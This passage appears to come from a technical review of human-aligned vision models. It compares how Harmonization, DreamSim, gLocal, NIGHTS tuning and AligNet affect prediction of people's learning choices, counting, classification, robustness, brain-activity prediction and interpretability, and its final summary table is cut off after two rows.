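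The same study suggests that people change how they learn during the task. The linear learner described the most people in the first 50 trials, the single-score strategy in the next 50 and the Gaussian process in the last 50. A single linear learner averages over these changes and may also hide part of what a linear transformation such as gLocal's does to the vectors.

The rules are a bigger problem for a test of transfer, because they come from human similarity judgements. gLocal was trained on odd-one-out answers from the same THINGS project, so the learning tasks are new to it but the images and the underlying dimensions are not. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how well gLocal would generalise elsewhere. They also found that networks were much better at the tasks when their vectors arranged the photographs more like the embedding did, with a correlation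 of 0.84. Task accuracy here therefore partly measures resemblance to the odd-one-out data.

The embedding has one set of scores per object, but participants saw particular photographs. A steel bucket and a plastic one would have the same metallic score if both photographs belonged to the object "bucket". A participant who sent the plastic bucket to Folty could be marked wrong under the rule even though she had judged the photograph correctly. A network that also responded to the plastic would predict her choice better than the embedding, which is one reason to score networks on people's choices as well as on correct answers.

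Finally, there are only two tasks, and they are similar. They share a photograph collection, three possible rules and complete feedback, and every rule depends on a single dimension, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated experiments would be. Demircan and colleagues suggest testing nonlinear rules and rules that don't come from the embedding. A nonlinear rule might be that Julty likes things that are metallic or edible but not both. The 2026 study tested other networks on the same recorded choices, so it didn't test whether the findings would hold for new rules or new participants.

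## What three alignment methods did on the learning tasks

Demircan and colleagues applied this procedure to the vectors of 86 networks. Seventeen had been aligned with people: seven with Harmonization, three with DreamSim and seven with gLocal. None of the three methods consistently improved choice prediction over baselines with the same architecture and pretraining data. Some Harmonization and gLocal networks predicted people's choices better than their baselines, while DreamSim made predictions worse overall. But task accuracy rose on average for Harmonization and gLocal.

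The study ranks every network by how well it predicted the choices in each task. The table counts how often an aligned network ranked above the unaligned network with the matching name.

| Method | Pairs | Better in category learning | Better in reward learning | Better in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 (EfficientNet-B0) |
| DreamSim | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 (DINO) |
| gLocal | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 (DINOv2 ViT-L) |

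The aligned network ranked higher in 12 of 34 comparisons. If alignment made no systematic difference, the expected number would be about 17. Because the comparisons share participants and photographs, the result is not good evidence that alignment does harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a general benefit.

### Harmonization and DreamSim

The Harmonization result is the least certain of the three because it differs between versions of the study. In a preprint version, Demircan and colleagues report that all the harmonised networks predicted choices worse than their baselines and had lower task accuracy, between 51% and 58%. The harmonised ResNet-50 had a McFadden's R² of 0.008 in category learning. In the conference proceedings, the same network ranks among networks that scored about 0.06, just below the ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.067.

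The proceedings version is more believable. A network that can tell apart ImageNet's 1,000 categories should be able to separate animals from other things fairly easily, so 51% accuracy looks like a fault in how the researchers extracted the vectors.

Even in the proceedings, one of the Harmonization pairs looks poorly matched. The harmonised LeViT has 8.9 million parameters, and the only unaligned LeViT in the rankings, LeViT-256, appears to be larger. This pair accounts for one of Harmonization's two wins in category learning.

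DreamSim's losses are much clearer. The preprint lists the negative log likelihood for most networks, and R² follows directly from it. A random model's total for the 10,920 category choices is $10{,}920 \times \ln 2 = 7{,}569$. The total for CLIP ViT-B/32 was 6,661, which gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{6{,}661}{7{,}569} = 0.120$$

DreamSim's version of CLIP scored 0.061 in category learning, about half the original CLIP's score. In reward learning, the score fell from 0.136 to 0.073. OpenCLIP also lost about half its score in category learning and 40% in reward learning.

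DreamSim's version of DINO was the exception, ranking above the ordinary DINO network of the same size in both tasks. The gain was small, from about 0.03 to just under 0.04 in category learning, and DINO had predicted people badly to begin with. One possible explanation is that training on NIGHTS, which makes a network more sensitive to pose, layout and colour, weakens distinctions such as the one between food and everything else. This would harm CLIP more than DINO if CLIP had represented those distinctions better before the training.

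### gLocal, network by network

The table shows R² and task accuracy before and after the gLocal transformation. The R² values come from the same list of negative log likelihoods.

| Network | Category learning R² | Reward learning R² | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.134 → 0.118 | 0.152 → 0.098 | 72% → 76% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | about 0.09 → 0.102 | about 0.13 → 0.084 | 69% → 74% |
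| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 0.104 → 0.077 | 0.090 → 0.068 | 71% → 71% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 0.048 → 0.101 | 0.040 → 0.074 | 65% → 74% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.041 → 0.022 | 0.035 → 0.041 | 65% → 63% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.067 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.077 | 66% → 71% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.051 → 0.056 | 0.094 → 0.075 | 65% → 70% |

gLocal clearly helped only one model, DINOv2 ViT-L. The model's R² roughly doubled in both tasks, and in category learning it exceeded that of the embedding used to generate the rules. The smaller DINOv2 was pretrained on the same data and underwent the same kind of transformation, but its category-learning score fell by almost half. Testing only one of these two models could therefore have suggested that gLocal helps or that it harms, depending on which one was chosen.

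Both ResNets gained five points of task accuracy, but each predicted choices better in only one of the two tasks and worse in the other. The task that improved was different for each ResNet. Averaged over both tasks, only DINOv2 ViT-L and ResNet-50 got better at predicting choices.

The result for CLIP ViT-L/14 also depends on the learner. The preprint labels an alternative learner "sparse", presumably because it relies on only a few of the numbers in each vector. With this learner, gLocal improved CLIP ViT-L/14's predictions in both tasks, perhaps because the transformation gathers the relevant information into fewer numbers. But the sparse learner predicted people's choices less well than the main one, with or without gLocal, so it is a weaker guide to how people learned.

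### The overlap between gLocal and the rules

gLocal had an advantage that the other two methods lacked, since it learned from the same kind of odd-one-out answers as the embedding behind the hidden rules. The metallic, food and animal dimensions are the three most prominent in that embedding. A transformation that predicts the odd-one-out answers well probably has to stretch the network's vectors along much the same directions. A learner would then find the rule sooner.

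This probably explains much of the rise in task accuracy for five of the seven networks, so the rise may not carry over to rules from another source.

The overlap may favour choice prediction much less than it favours accuracy. The embedding had the highest task accuracy in the preprint's list, 78%, but 16 of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than it did in category learning, and seven did in reward learning. A network that comes to resemble the embedding may therefore learn the rule better and still predict people's choices less well. gLocal's choice predictions improved unevenly even on tasks that should have suited it, but this may count less against the method than it first seems to.

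CLIP ViT-L/14 fits this account. gLocal raised its similarity to the embedding from 0.58 to 0.82, on a measure defined below that has a maximum of 1. Its task accuracy moved towards the embedding's. Its choice prediction had been far above the embedding's scores of 0.078 in category learning and 0.113 in reward learning, and fell towards them. OpenCLIP doesn't fit the account, because its predictions became worse in both tasks even though its similarity to the embedding hardly changed (0.57 to 0.56).

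AligNet learned from the same THINGS answers, so a test on these learning tasks would have the same overlap. No such test seems to have been published. The Decoder, reporting on the *Nature* study, describes AligNet's models as more robust and better at generalising, but neither property is a measure of how well they predict participants' choices. The 2026 study that reused the recorded choices examined other networks. The choices and code are public, so testing AligNet would mostly require extracting its vectors for the photographs that participants saw.

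### Three measures of how the vectors changed

Demircan and colleagues calculated three properties of each representation to see how alignment had changed the vectors. They had already found that all three correlated with choice prediction across the networks.

Class separation measures how tightly the photographs of each object cluster together:

$$1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

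Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between photographs of the same object, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all photographs. *DreamSim* uses the same distance. If two photographs of kettles are typically 0.3 apart and two randomly chosen photographs are typically 0.6 apart, the class separation is 0.5.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar a network's vectors are to the embedding behind the tasks:

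$$\text{CKA}(T, X) = \frac{\lVert X^\top T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert T^\top T \rVert_F \, \lVert X^\top X \rVert_F}$$

Each row of $X$ holds the network's vector for one photograph, and the same row of $T$ holds the embedding's scores for that photograph. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $X$ and $T$ each hold only one number per photograph, with the averages subtracted, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if all the vectors are rotated or multiplied by a constant.

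Intrinsic dimensionality estimates in how many independent directions the vectors really vary. A sheet of paper rolled up in a room has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, although each point on it has three coordinates. For each photograph $i$, the method finds the distances to its nearest neighbour ($r_1$) and second-nearest neighbour ($r_2$) and takes the ratio $\mu_i = r_2/r_1$. In $d$ dimensions, the share of photographs with a ratio below $\mu$ should be about

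$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

Plotting $-\log(1 - F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$ therefore gives a straight line with slope $d$, and the researchers estimate $d$ from the slope of the best-fitting line. Half of the ratios should be below 1.41 in two dimensions and below 1.04 in twenty, because the second neighbour is seldom much further away than the first when more directions are available.

| Measure | Correlation with choice prediction | Harmonization | DreamSim | gLocal |
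|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation | 0.29 | Fell for every network | Fell for every network | Rose for every network |
| Similarity to the task embedding | 0.67 | Fell | Fell | Rose for most |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −0.32 | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | Fell for all but one |

For most networks, gLocal moved all three measures in the direction that the correlations linked to better performance. For CLIP ResNet-50, class separation rose from 0.58 to 0.84, similarity to the embedding rose from 0.64 to 0.79, and intrinsic dimensionality fell from 17.9 to 17.1. But the network's R² in reward learning dropped by about a third.

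Networks that were more similar to the embedding were usually much better at the tasks. Harmonization made networks less similar to it, but their task accuracy rose on average. Here too, correlations across networks are a poor guide to what happens when an alignment method changes one of the measures directly.

### Did the aligned networks agree better on other judgements?

A method might fail on the learning tasks because it had failed to align the networks. Demircan and colleagues therefore tested the aligned networks on two sets of similarity judgements, NIGHTS and part of Peterson's ratings.

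DreamSim improved agreement with people on NIGHTS, its training data, and gave mixed results on Peterson's ratings. The training therefore worked as Fu and colleagues intended, so DreamSim's worse results on the learning tasks are a failure to transfer. Harmonization slightly improved average agreement with people on both datasets, which is a small transfer because it trains networks on click maps, not similarity judgements.

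gLocal's results were mixed on both sets, but these were hard tests for it. It mainly rearranges broad categories, and neither NIGHTS nor the available single-category ratings could show much of that change.

### What did predict people's choices

CLIP models, a group in which Demircan and colleagues include relatives such as OpenCLIP, were the best predictors in both tasks. In category learning, 16 networks beat the embedding. Fourteen of them were CLIP models, including the top seven, and the other two were ViT-H/14, a very large image classifier, and the gLocal version of DINOv2 ViT-L. In reward learning, seven networks beat the embedding. The top six were CLIP models and the seventh was ViT-H/14.

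Larger networks also tended to predict choices better, with a correlation of 0.48 between R² and the number of parameters. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, by contrast, larger networks did not consistently do better on the odd-one-out task. Demircan and colleagues suspect that size matters more for learning tasks because they demand more of a representation than similarity judgements do.

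Part of the difference may simply be because the 0.48 figure pools networks with very different training, and many of the largest are CLIP models. Within a single family, size predicted scores less reliably. Scores rose with size among the four ConvNeXt classifiers in both tasks, but in reward learning ResNet-18 scored 0.094 and ResNet-152, with five times as many parameters, scored 0.039.

The number of training images had a slightly higher correlation with choice prediction, 0.52. It may matter mainly because it improves task accuracy, which correlated at 0.73 with choice prediction and also at 0.73 with the number of images. A partial correlation estimates what would remain among networks with equal task accuracy:

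$$\frac{0.52 - 0.73 \times 0.73}{1 - 0.73^2} \approx -0.03$$

For the number of images, almost none of the correlation remains. For model size, which correlated less strongly with task accuracy (0.45), the same calculation leaves about 0.25. These figures are rough because the correlations don't all cover exactly the same networks, but they suggest that extra images helped predict people mostly by making the learner better at the task.

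### Language-image training as a positive control

CLIP models also had the most training images, so data alone could explain their lead. To test this, Demircan and colleagues used networks from SLIP, a project by Norman Mu and colleagues. These networks come in three sizes, and all were trained on the same 15 million photographs. At each size, only the loss differs. The CLIP loss pulls the vector of a photograph towards the vector of its caption. The SimCLR loss uses no text. It pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of a photograph and pushes them away from those of other photographs. A third set of networks used both losses.

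The table gives R² for each network, again calculated from the preprint's negative log likelihoods.

| Task and network size | SimCLR (images only) | CLIP (images and captions) | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category learning, small | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Category learning, base | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Category learning, large | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Reward learning, small | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
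| Reward learning, base | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Reward learning, large | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.092 |

CLIP beat SimCLR in all six comparisons, and the combination was best every time, though only slightly for the base network in reward learning. Task accuracy followed the same order.

This comparison serves as a positive control for the alignment methods, a check that the test can detect an effect when there is one. CLIP consistently did better than SimCLR on the learning tasks, even though the differences were small, between 0.004 and 0.031. This suggests that the tasks were not too noisy to show an improvement. Several of gLocal's changes were larger than those differences, and they went in both directions. An alignment method that reliably added 0.02 would probably have stood out with seven networks to test it on, though it would have been harder to detect with DreamSim's three.

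The comparison is another reason to distrust the three measures of the vectors. At every size, SimCLR networks had higher class separation than CLIP networks, greater similarity to the task embedding and lower intrinsic dimensionality. All three differences implied that SimCLR would predict people better, but it always predicted them worse.

Demircan and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss. A photograph with a caption may carry more information than two altered copies of the same photograph, so CLIP may have had better data as well as a different objective. Captions also record human judgements about what matters in a picture. Someone who captions a picture "my new kettle" has named the object and ignored the wallpaper behind it. CLIP's advantage may therefore also come from human data, since it learned from millions of captions that people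 wrote for reasons other than aligning a network.

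## What aligned vision models gain and lose on other tasks

Developers usually want a vision model to give correct answers, even when people would answer differently. Alignment has helped more on such tasks than it did in predicting people's choices in the learning tasks, but it has also made some results worse. The effect depends largely on whether the human judgements concerned the same image features as the task. Almost all the tests below compare an aligned network with its own base model. This baseline is matched, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human data from the effects of extra training, new pictures and, for AligNet, a strong teacher.

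### Counting after tuning on NIGHTS

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations*, treated training on human judgements as a second stage of pretraining. They took five networks of the same size (DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SynCLR, which was trained on generated images) and fine-tuned them on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets. They also tuned DreamSim's combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. They used the same loss and low-rank additions as DreamSim. They then froze each network and tested its vectors on tasks unrelated to judging similarity.

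One task was to count the objects in a picture. The method finds the training pictures whose vectors are closest to the new picture's vector and uses their object counts to predict the new one. It can work only if pictures with similar numbers of objects have similar vectors.

The aligned networks had lower errors in 35 of 36 comparisons and a very slightly higher error in the other. The comparisons cover six networks, three datasets and two measures of error, but both measures score the same predictions, so there are only 18 separate tests. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average number of objects by which a prediction was wrong) before and after tuning.

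| Network | Clevr-Count | FSC147 | CARPK |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.25 → 1.08 | 44.1 → 41.3 | 51.4 → 48.7 |
| DINOv2 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 57.5 → 44.9 | 52.4 → 52.1 |
| CLIP | 1.09 → 0.81 | 59.1 → 53.2 | 52.5 → 52.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.97 → 0.80 | 54.4 → 50.2 | 54.1 → 49.9 |
| SynCLR | 1.05 → 0.98 | 50.6 → 46.4 | 54.3 → 51.3 |
| Combination | 1.10 → 0.83 | 48.4 → 45.4 | 49.6 → 48.4 |

The error fell by 7% to 29% on Clevr-Count, which consists of computer-generated scenes with a few simple shapes. On CARPK, which shows car parks from above, it fell by less than 8% and remained at around 50 cars, so none of these networks would be much use for counting parked cars.

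Sundaram and colleagues found the gain somewhat surprising, because people had judged whole images and had not been asked to count. They explain it by pointing out that the images in many NIGHTS triplets contain different numbers of objects. Suppose the reference shows three oranges, one option shows three and the other shows six. If people choose the option with three, the loss pulls its vector towards the reference's and pushes the vector of the option with six away. Over many such triplets, the network's vectors become more sensitive to number.

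The pattern of gains fits this account fairly well. NIGHTS pictures contain few objects, and the proportional gains were generally largest on Clevr-Count, whose pictures also contain few objects. But a much better test would be to remove the triplets whose pictures differ in the number of objects and tune the networks again, because pictures with similar layouts often contain similar numbers of objects.

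The result also depends on how the counting is scored. Sundaram and colleagues trained linear probes to classify the Clevr scenes by their number of objects, and five of the six aligned networks did worse than their base models. SynCLR fell from 90.9% to 81.7%. The researchers suggest that classification suits this task badly because it treats all wrong counts as equally wrong. For example, a model that counts eight of ten scenes correctly but is off by five objects on the other two has an accuracy of 80% and an average error of 1 object. A model that counts seven correctly and is off by one object on the other three has a lower accuracy, 70%, but a smaller average error, 0.3 objects.

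The difference in method may be another reason. A nearest-neighbour method uses the whole vector, so it benefits if tuning makes number more prominent. A linear probe with plenty of labelled examples can find the information about number even where it isn't prominent, so it has less to gain from the tuning, and it does worse if the tuning has removed information. The two tests differed in both scoring and method, so they don't show which explanation matters more.

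### Retrieval, segmentation and depth

Tuning on NIGHTS also improved all six networks on a shopping task, in which they had to match a piece of clothing in a customer's photograph to the same item among 21,438 shop pictures. The share of searches in which the closest picture was correct rose by 2 to 4 percentage points for the single networks and from 13.5% to 23.4% for the combination.

Sundaram and colleagues then used the networks to choose examples for OpenFlamingo, a model that handles both images and text. For each new image, a network picked the three most similar labelled images, which OpenFlamingo received as examples before classifying the new one. OpenFlamingo did better with examples from the aligned networks on four varied datasets, which included medical images of the retina and scenes from a game. A second model, IDEFICS2, also improved.

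Segmentation and depth estimation require more local information. Segmentation identifies which object each part of an image belongs to, and depth estimation predicts how far away each part is. The networks tested here are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches and compute a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. Nobody had judged single patches, so Sundaram and colleagues averaged an image's patch vectors, joined the average to the whole-image vector and applied the NIGHTS loss to the result. After tuning, they froze the network and trained one linear layer to predict objects or depths from the patch vectors.

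They tested only DINO and DINOv2 in this way. The aligned networks won 16 of 20 comparisons on segmentation and 27 of 36 on depth, but DINO improved far more consistently than DINOv2. Aligned DINO won all 10 of its segmentation comparisons and 17 of 18 on depth. Aligned DINOv2 did little better than chance, winning 6 of 10 on segmentation and 10 of 18 on depth.

DINOv2 won most of its segmentation comparisons, but its wins were also smaller than its losses on the main measure, intersection over union (the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover). On average, this measure fell by 1.3 points for DINOv2 and rose by 1.8 points for DINO. In depth estimation, DINOv2's root mean squared error rose by 6% and 7.5% on two of the three tests and fell by 2% on the third.

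DINOv2's four segmentation losses were all on datasets used in its pretraining. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning on other pictures may have moved the network away from material it already handled well. The depth results fit this explanation poorly, since aligned DINOv2 improved on SUN-RGBD, which was also used in its pretraining. A simpler possibility is that DINOv2 was the stronger network on many of these tests and had less to gain.

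### Losses in classification

To test classification, Sundaram and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network's frozen vectors, using VTAB, a benchmark of 19 datasets. Seven of the datasets contain natural images, such as photographs of flowers, pets and scenery. Across six networks and these seven datasets, the aligned network scored lower than the original in 35 of 42 comparisons.

The median loss was 2.5 points and the largest was 6.7, for OpenCLIP. Many of the base models were close to 100%, so even a small fall in accuracy can mean many more errors. On one dataset DINOv2 fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, so its error rate more than doubled. Five of the aligned networks' seven wins came from a single dataset, apparently the one with photographs of house numbers. On the other datasets, the aligned networks lost 34 of 36 comparisons.

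Training on NIGHTS rewards a network for placing pictures with similar poses, layouts and colours close together. This doesn't help it tell apart two bird species that perch in the same way, and may make that harder. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the aligned networks got worse at fine distinctions, and that judgements about broader meaning might suit classification better.

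Changes on medical and satellite images were mostly small. Results were mixed on eight further datasets about scene structure, but every aligned network improved on three of them, which test the position or orientation of objects. Those gains ranged from 4 to 22 points, much larger than the typical loss on natural images. A linear probe can therefore benefit from NIGHTS when its task depends on pose and layout.

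The classification losses are consistent with the suggestion that tuning on NIGHTS weakened the broad distinctions DreamSim's networks needed in the learning tasks. But the two results are only loosely comparable, because the learning tasks gave the learner at most 120 examples, far fewer than most of these probes had.

### Which human judgements help?

The counting gain might have come from any extra training on triplets. To check this, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same settings and the same number of triplets from three other sources. Two were BAPPS, which uses distorted image patches, and THINGS. The third used ImageNet categories instead of similarity judgements. Each triplet had two photographs from one category and one from another, and the two from the same category counted as more similar.

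| Triplets used for tuning | Counting and clothing retrieval | Natural image classification |
|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | Largest improvement | Worse than the base model |
| BAPPS | Little change | Worse, but sometimes better than NIGHTS |
| THINGS | Worse overall | Worse than the base model |
| ImageNet categories | Little change | Worse, but sometimes better than NIGHTS |

(The classification column describes DINO on a subset of VTAB.)

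NIGHTS also did best for segmentation and depth, where the other datasets often made DINO worse. The comparison with the base model lacks a control with non-human labels, and the ImageNet triplets come closest to one. Tuning on them used the same loss, low-rank additions and amount of training as tuning on NIGHTS, but changed the results little, so the gain from NIGHTS can't have come from tuning alone.

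They don't isolate the effect of the human answers, however, because they also contained different pictures. NIGHTS triplets show three generated versions of one subject, which forces the network to attend to details such as number and pose, whoever supplies the answers. Training on a strong network's answers to the same triplets might have helped too. SynCLR had already learned from generated pictures and still improved at counting, which is some evidence that the gains don't come only from exposure to such pictures. But it improved least of the six networks on Clevr-Count, so the new pictures may have helped the others.

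The amount of tuning also matters. For clothing retrieval, performance rose quickly and then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the base model's. With 16 triplets per step, 1,000 steps is only slightly more than one pass through the data. Sundaram and colleagues trained their main models for up to eight passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out NIGHTS triplets. Selecting for agreement with people may have lowered performance on other tasks. Stopping earlier, or choosing the stopping point on a task other than NIGHTS, would probably produce a better general-purpose network.

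The THINGS answers can still be useful for machine learning, despite the results of this ablation. AligNet uses a teacher model to extend the same answers, and it improved performance on most of the tasks on which Muttenthaler and colleagues tested it, although fine-tuning directly on THINGS did harm in their experiments too. The tasks also differed, since AligNet's were mostly about recognising categories, where one would expect THINGS to help, while the ablation found THINGS harmful for counting and matching clothes.

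### AligNet against its base models

Muttenthaler and colleagues first tested one-shot classification, in which a linear probe learns from a single labelled photograph per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, with datasets ranging from birds and flowers to scenes. Some gains were large, such as on photographs of pets, where DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. The distillation control showed that most of the improvement in one-shot classification didn't need the human judgements.

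With ten labelled photographs per category, the average gain was 2.4 points for the small ImageNet classifier, 6.3 for the medium one and 8.3 for the large one. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a larger network can learn the new information more easily. The large classifier also needed more correction, since its agreement with people on THINGS was barely above chance before the training.

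AligNet kept most of its benefit for learning from few examples when the researchers cut either its 10 million triplets or its photographs by a factor of up to 100. Direct tuning did harm even with 4.70 million THINGS answers, so a shortage of answers can't be the whole reason it failed. The random choice of triplets and the all-or-nothing answers may have mattered more.

On the BREEDS benchmarks, a probe might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every network in the main comparison on all four tests, and the weakest networks gained most. Among the ImageNet classifiers, the largest did worst before AligNet training and best after it.

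Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from random starting weights on AligNet's triplets alone. It matched the pretrained and aligned networks on two of the BREEDS tests and came fairly close on the other two. But in one-shot ImageNet classification it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The triplets therefore seem to contain most of the information about broad categories that BREEDS requires, but much less of the detail needed to tell species apart.

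The BREEDS tests may be easier for AligNet than they look, because their photographs come from ImageNet, as do AligNet's triplets. The poodles are new to the probe, but the network may already have been trained on triplets that grouped poodles with other dogs. The gain still matters, because the ImageNet classifiers were pretrained on the same photographs and did worse without AligNet. But BREEDS can't show how well AligNet would work on kinds of animals that are absent from its training data.

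Even the teacher improved on BREEDS after fine-tuning on the triplets it had labelled. It had no stronger model to copy, so the gain probably came either from the human adjustment or from the way each triplet combines two images from one cluster with one from another. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own unadjusted answers would distinguish between these explanations.

### Robustness, and stronger base models

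AligNet raised the accuracy of all the networks in the main comparison on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers, by up to 9.5 points. The average gain in the fuller set of experiments was 5.6 points. Average accuracy rose less on other robustness tests, by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C (noisy and blurred pictures) and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R (sketches, sculptures and other renditions of objects). The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both.

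Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a sign that AligNet clarifies a network's concepts but does little when damage or artistic style makes a picture hard to interpret. That seems reasonable, because the THINGS answers are about clear photographs of objects.

They also compared AligNet with published results for other training methods, where the baseline is much weaker. An ordinary ViT-B scored 34.3% on ImageNet-C in the published results, and their own ViT-B with AligNet scored 72.3%. A large part of this 38-point gap almost certainly comes from differences in training or scoring, because the average gain over the networks' own base models was only 1.8 points. The same caution applies to their finding that AligNet is about as good for robustness as adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

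Stronger base models generally gained less. AligNet helped CLIP learn from few examples more than it helped SigLIP, but CLIP still performed worse than SigLIP. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger version of SigLIP, improved on most of the tests with few examples and most of the BREEDS tests, but the effect on its robustness was negligible or negative.

This could mean that better pretraining gradually supplies what the human judgements used to add, or that SigLIP2 had little to learn from a teacher based on the older SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues propose using the largest SigLIP2 as the teacher, which would help decide between these explanations. If SigLIP2 networks still became no more robust with a stronger teacher, the human judgements would be of little practical use for improving robustness, although they might still improve agreement with people.

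AligNet didn't seem to damage models' perception of low-level detail. On BAPPS, their agreement with people changed by less than two points in every test, and it usually improved.

### The older methods

Some of the hope for AligNet came from gLocal's earlier success in learning from few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues added gLocal to Tip-Adapter, a method that classifies images by combining CLIP's knowledge of category names with a lookup among a few labelled photographs. They reported that this improved results on CIFAR-100 by 6.3% to 18.7% over Tip-Adapter alone, depending on the CLIP network. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same network and labelled photographs. The gains also took little compute, since gLocal needs no retraining.

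Fel and colleagues presented Harmonization as a way to raise both ImageNet accuracy and agreement on ClickMe. In the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, changing the weight of the human term hardly affected accuracy, but the experiment didn't include a version without that term for comparison.

### Predicting brain activity

An aligned network might also be a better model of how people see, even where it doesn't classify more accurately. One test is to show people or monkeys the same pictures as the network, fit a linear model that predicts their recorded brain activity from the network's vectors, and check its predictions on new pictures.

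Researchers can also use the recordings themselves as training data. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, started from networks pretrained in the usual way. They fitted the linear model, froze it, and then changed the network's weights to make the predicted activity match the recordings. Batches of brain data alternated with batches of ImageNet photographs, for which the network still had to give the right label. The complete loss was

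$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{img}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{neural}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}$ is the squared error in predicting brain activity, and the two constants set how much each counts. If $\lambda_{\text{img}}$ were zero, nothing in the loss would protect the network's ability to classify. The design therefore has the same purpose as gLocal's local loss, which is to add biological data without losing what pretraining achieved.

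Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on one of six datasets at a time, then averaged how well it predicted recordings from all their datasets. They compared this average with that of the same network before fine-tuning. Training on five of the six datasets improved the average. The gains were moderate but consistent, grew as the researchers used more recordings, and extended to other datasets and other ways of recording the brain. Training on the sixth dataset, a noisy set of electrical recordings from the scalp, made the predictions slightly worse.

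This is transfer, but it is narrower than transfer to a learning task, because the subjects in every dataset were looking at pictures and did not have to discover a rule. Some of the recordings also came from macaques rather than humans. Gokce and colleagues found that larger models and more pretraining data bring smaller and smaller improvements in predicting brain responses. But the gains from fine-tuning on recordings did not level off within the range of data available, so fine-tuning is a promising addition to pretraining.

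AligNet may also help with brain prediction indirectly, because it makes networks with different pretraining much more similar to one another. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgements and activity in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

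But this is another correlation across networks, and such correlations were poor predictors of the effects of alignment in the learning tasks. A network could also come to resemble its neighbours by copying the same teacher. Comparing AligNet networks with their base models and the distillation control would show whether human judgements improve brain prediction.

### Are aligned features easier to interpret?

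If a network organises images more like people do, people might find its features easier to understand. The evidence for this is suggestive but mostly indirect.

Colin and colleagues compared two ordinary classifiers with four newer networks trained on broader data or without labels. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's vectors down into thousands of features, each active on only a few images. The table gives participants' scores for pointing to a feature in a new image, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100.

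| Network | Score for locating features |
|---|---|
| ViT-B classifier | 86.0 |
| ViT-S classifier | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 |

All four newer networks scored below the ViT-B classifier, which is about the same size. A network's performance on other tasks didn't predict its score. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which they located least accurately.

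The main reason to expect alignment to help is that, across these six networks, those that agreed more with people about broad categories had features that were easier to interpret. But the AligNet experiments included four networks with the same names, and ranking those by their THINGS scores reverses their order in the table. DINOv2 agreed with people most, followed by SigLIP, the ViT-S classifier and the ViT-B classifier.

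The most likely reason is that the two teams used different versions of the classifiers. The AligNet experiments used classifiers trained only on ImageNet, and a classifier pretrained on more images can agree with people much better. Even so, a correlation based on six networks is fragile if using a different version of one or two of them could reverse it.

Mahner and colleagues offer some support from a larger sample. They asked people to label what the top images on each dimension had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of cases for the dimensions that few models shared, but in only 4% for the most widely shared dimensions. Since AligNet makes networks more alike, it might replace some of the unclear dimensions with clear ones. But it might also leave them in place, because the study found that rare dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarities as common ones.

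Comparing aligned and unaligned versions of the same network avoids most of these problems. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* makes this comparison with models from the same family. For now, the correlations justify testing whether alignment makes features clearer, but they are too weak to recommend alignment for that purpose.

### The results side by side

In the table, a win means the aligned network did better than the baseline. The number of wins can be a poor guide to the size of the effect, especially where several measures score the same predictions.

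| Task | Method | Baseline | Wins | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Tuning on NIGHTS | Base model | 35 of 36 | Error down 7–29% on Clevr-Count, under 8% on CARPK |
| Finding the same clothes | Tuning on NIGHTS | Base model | 18 of 18 | Up 2–4 points for single networks, 10 for the combination |
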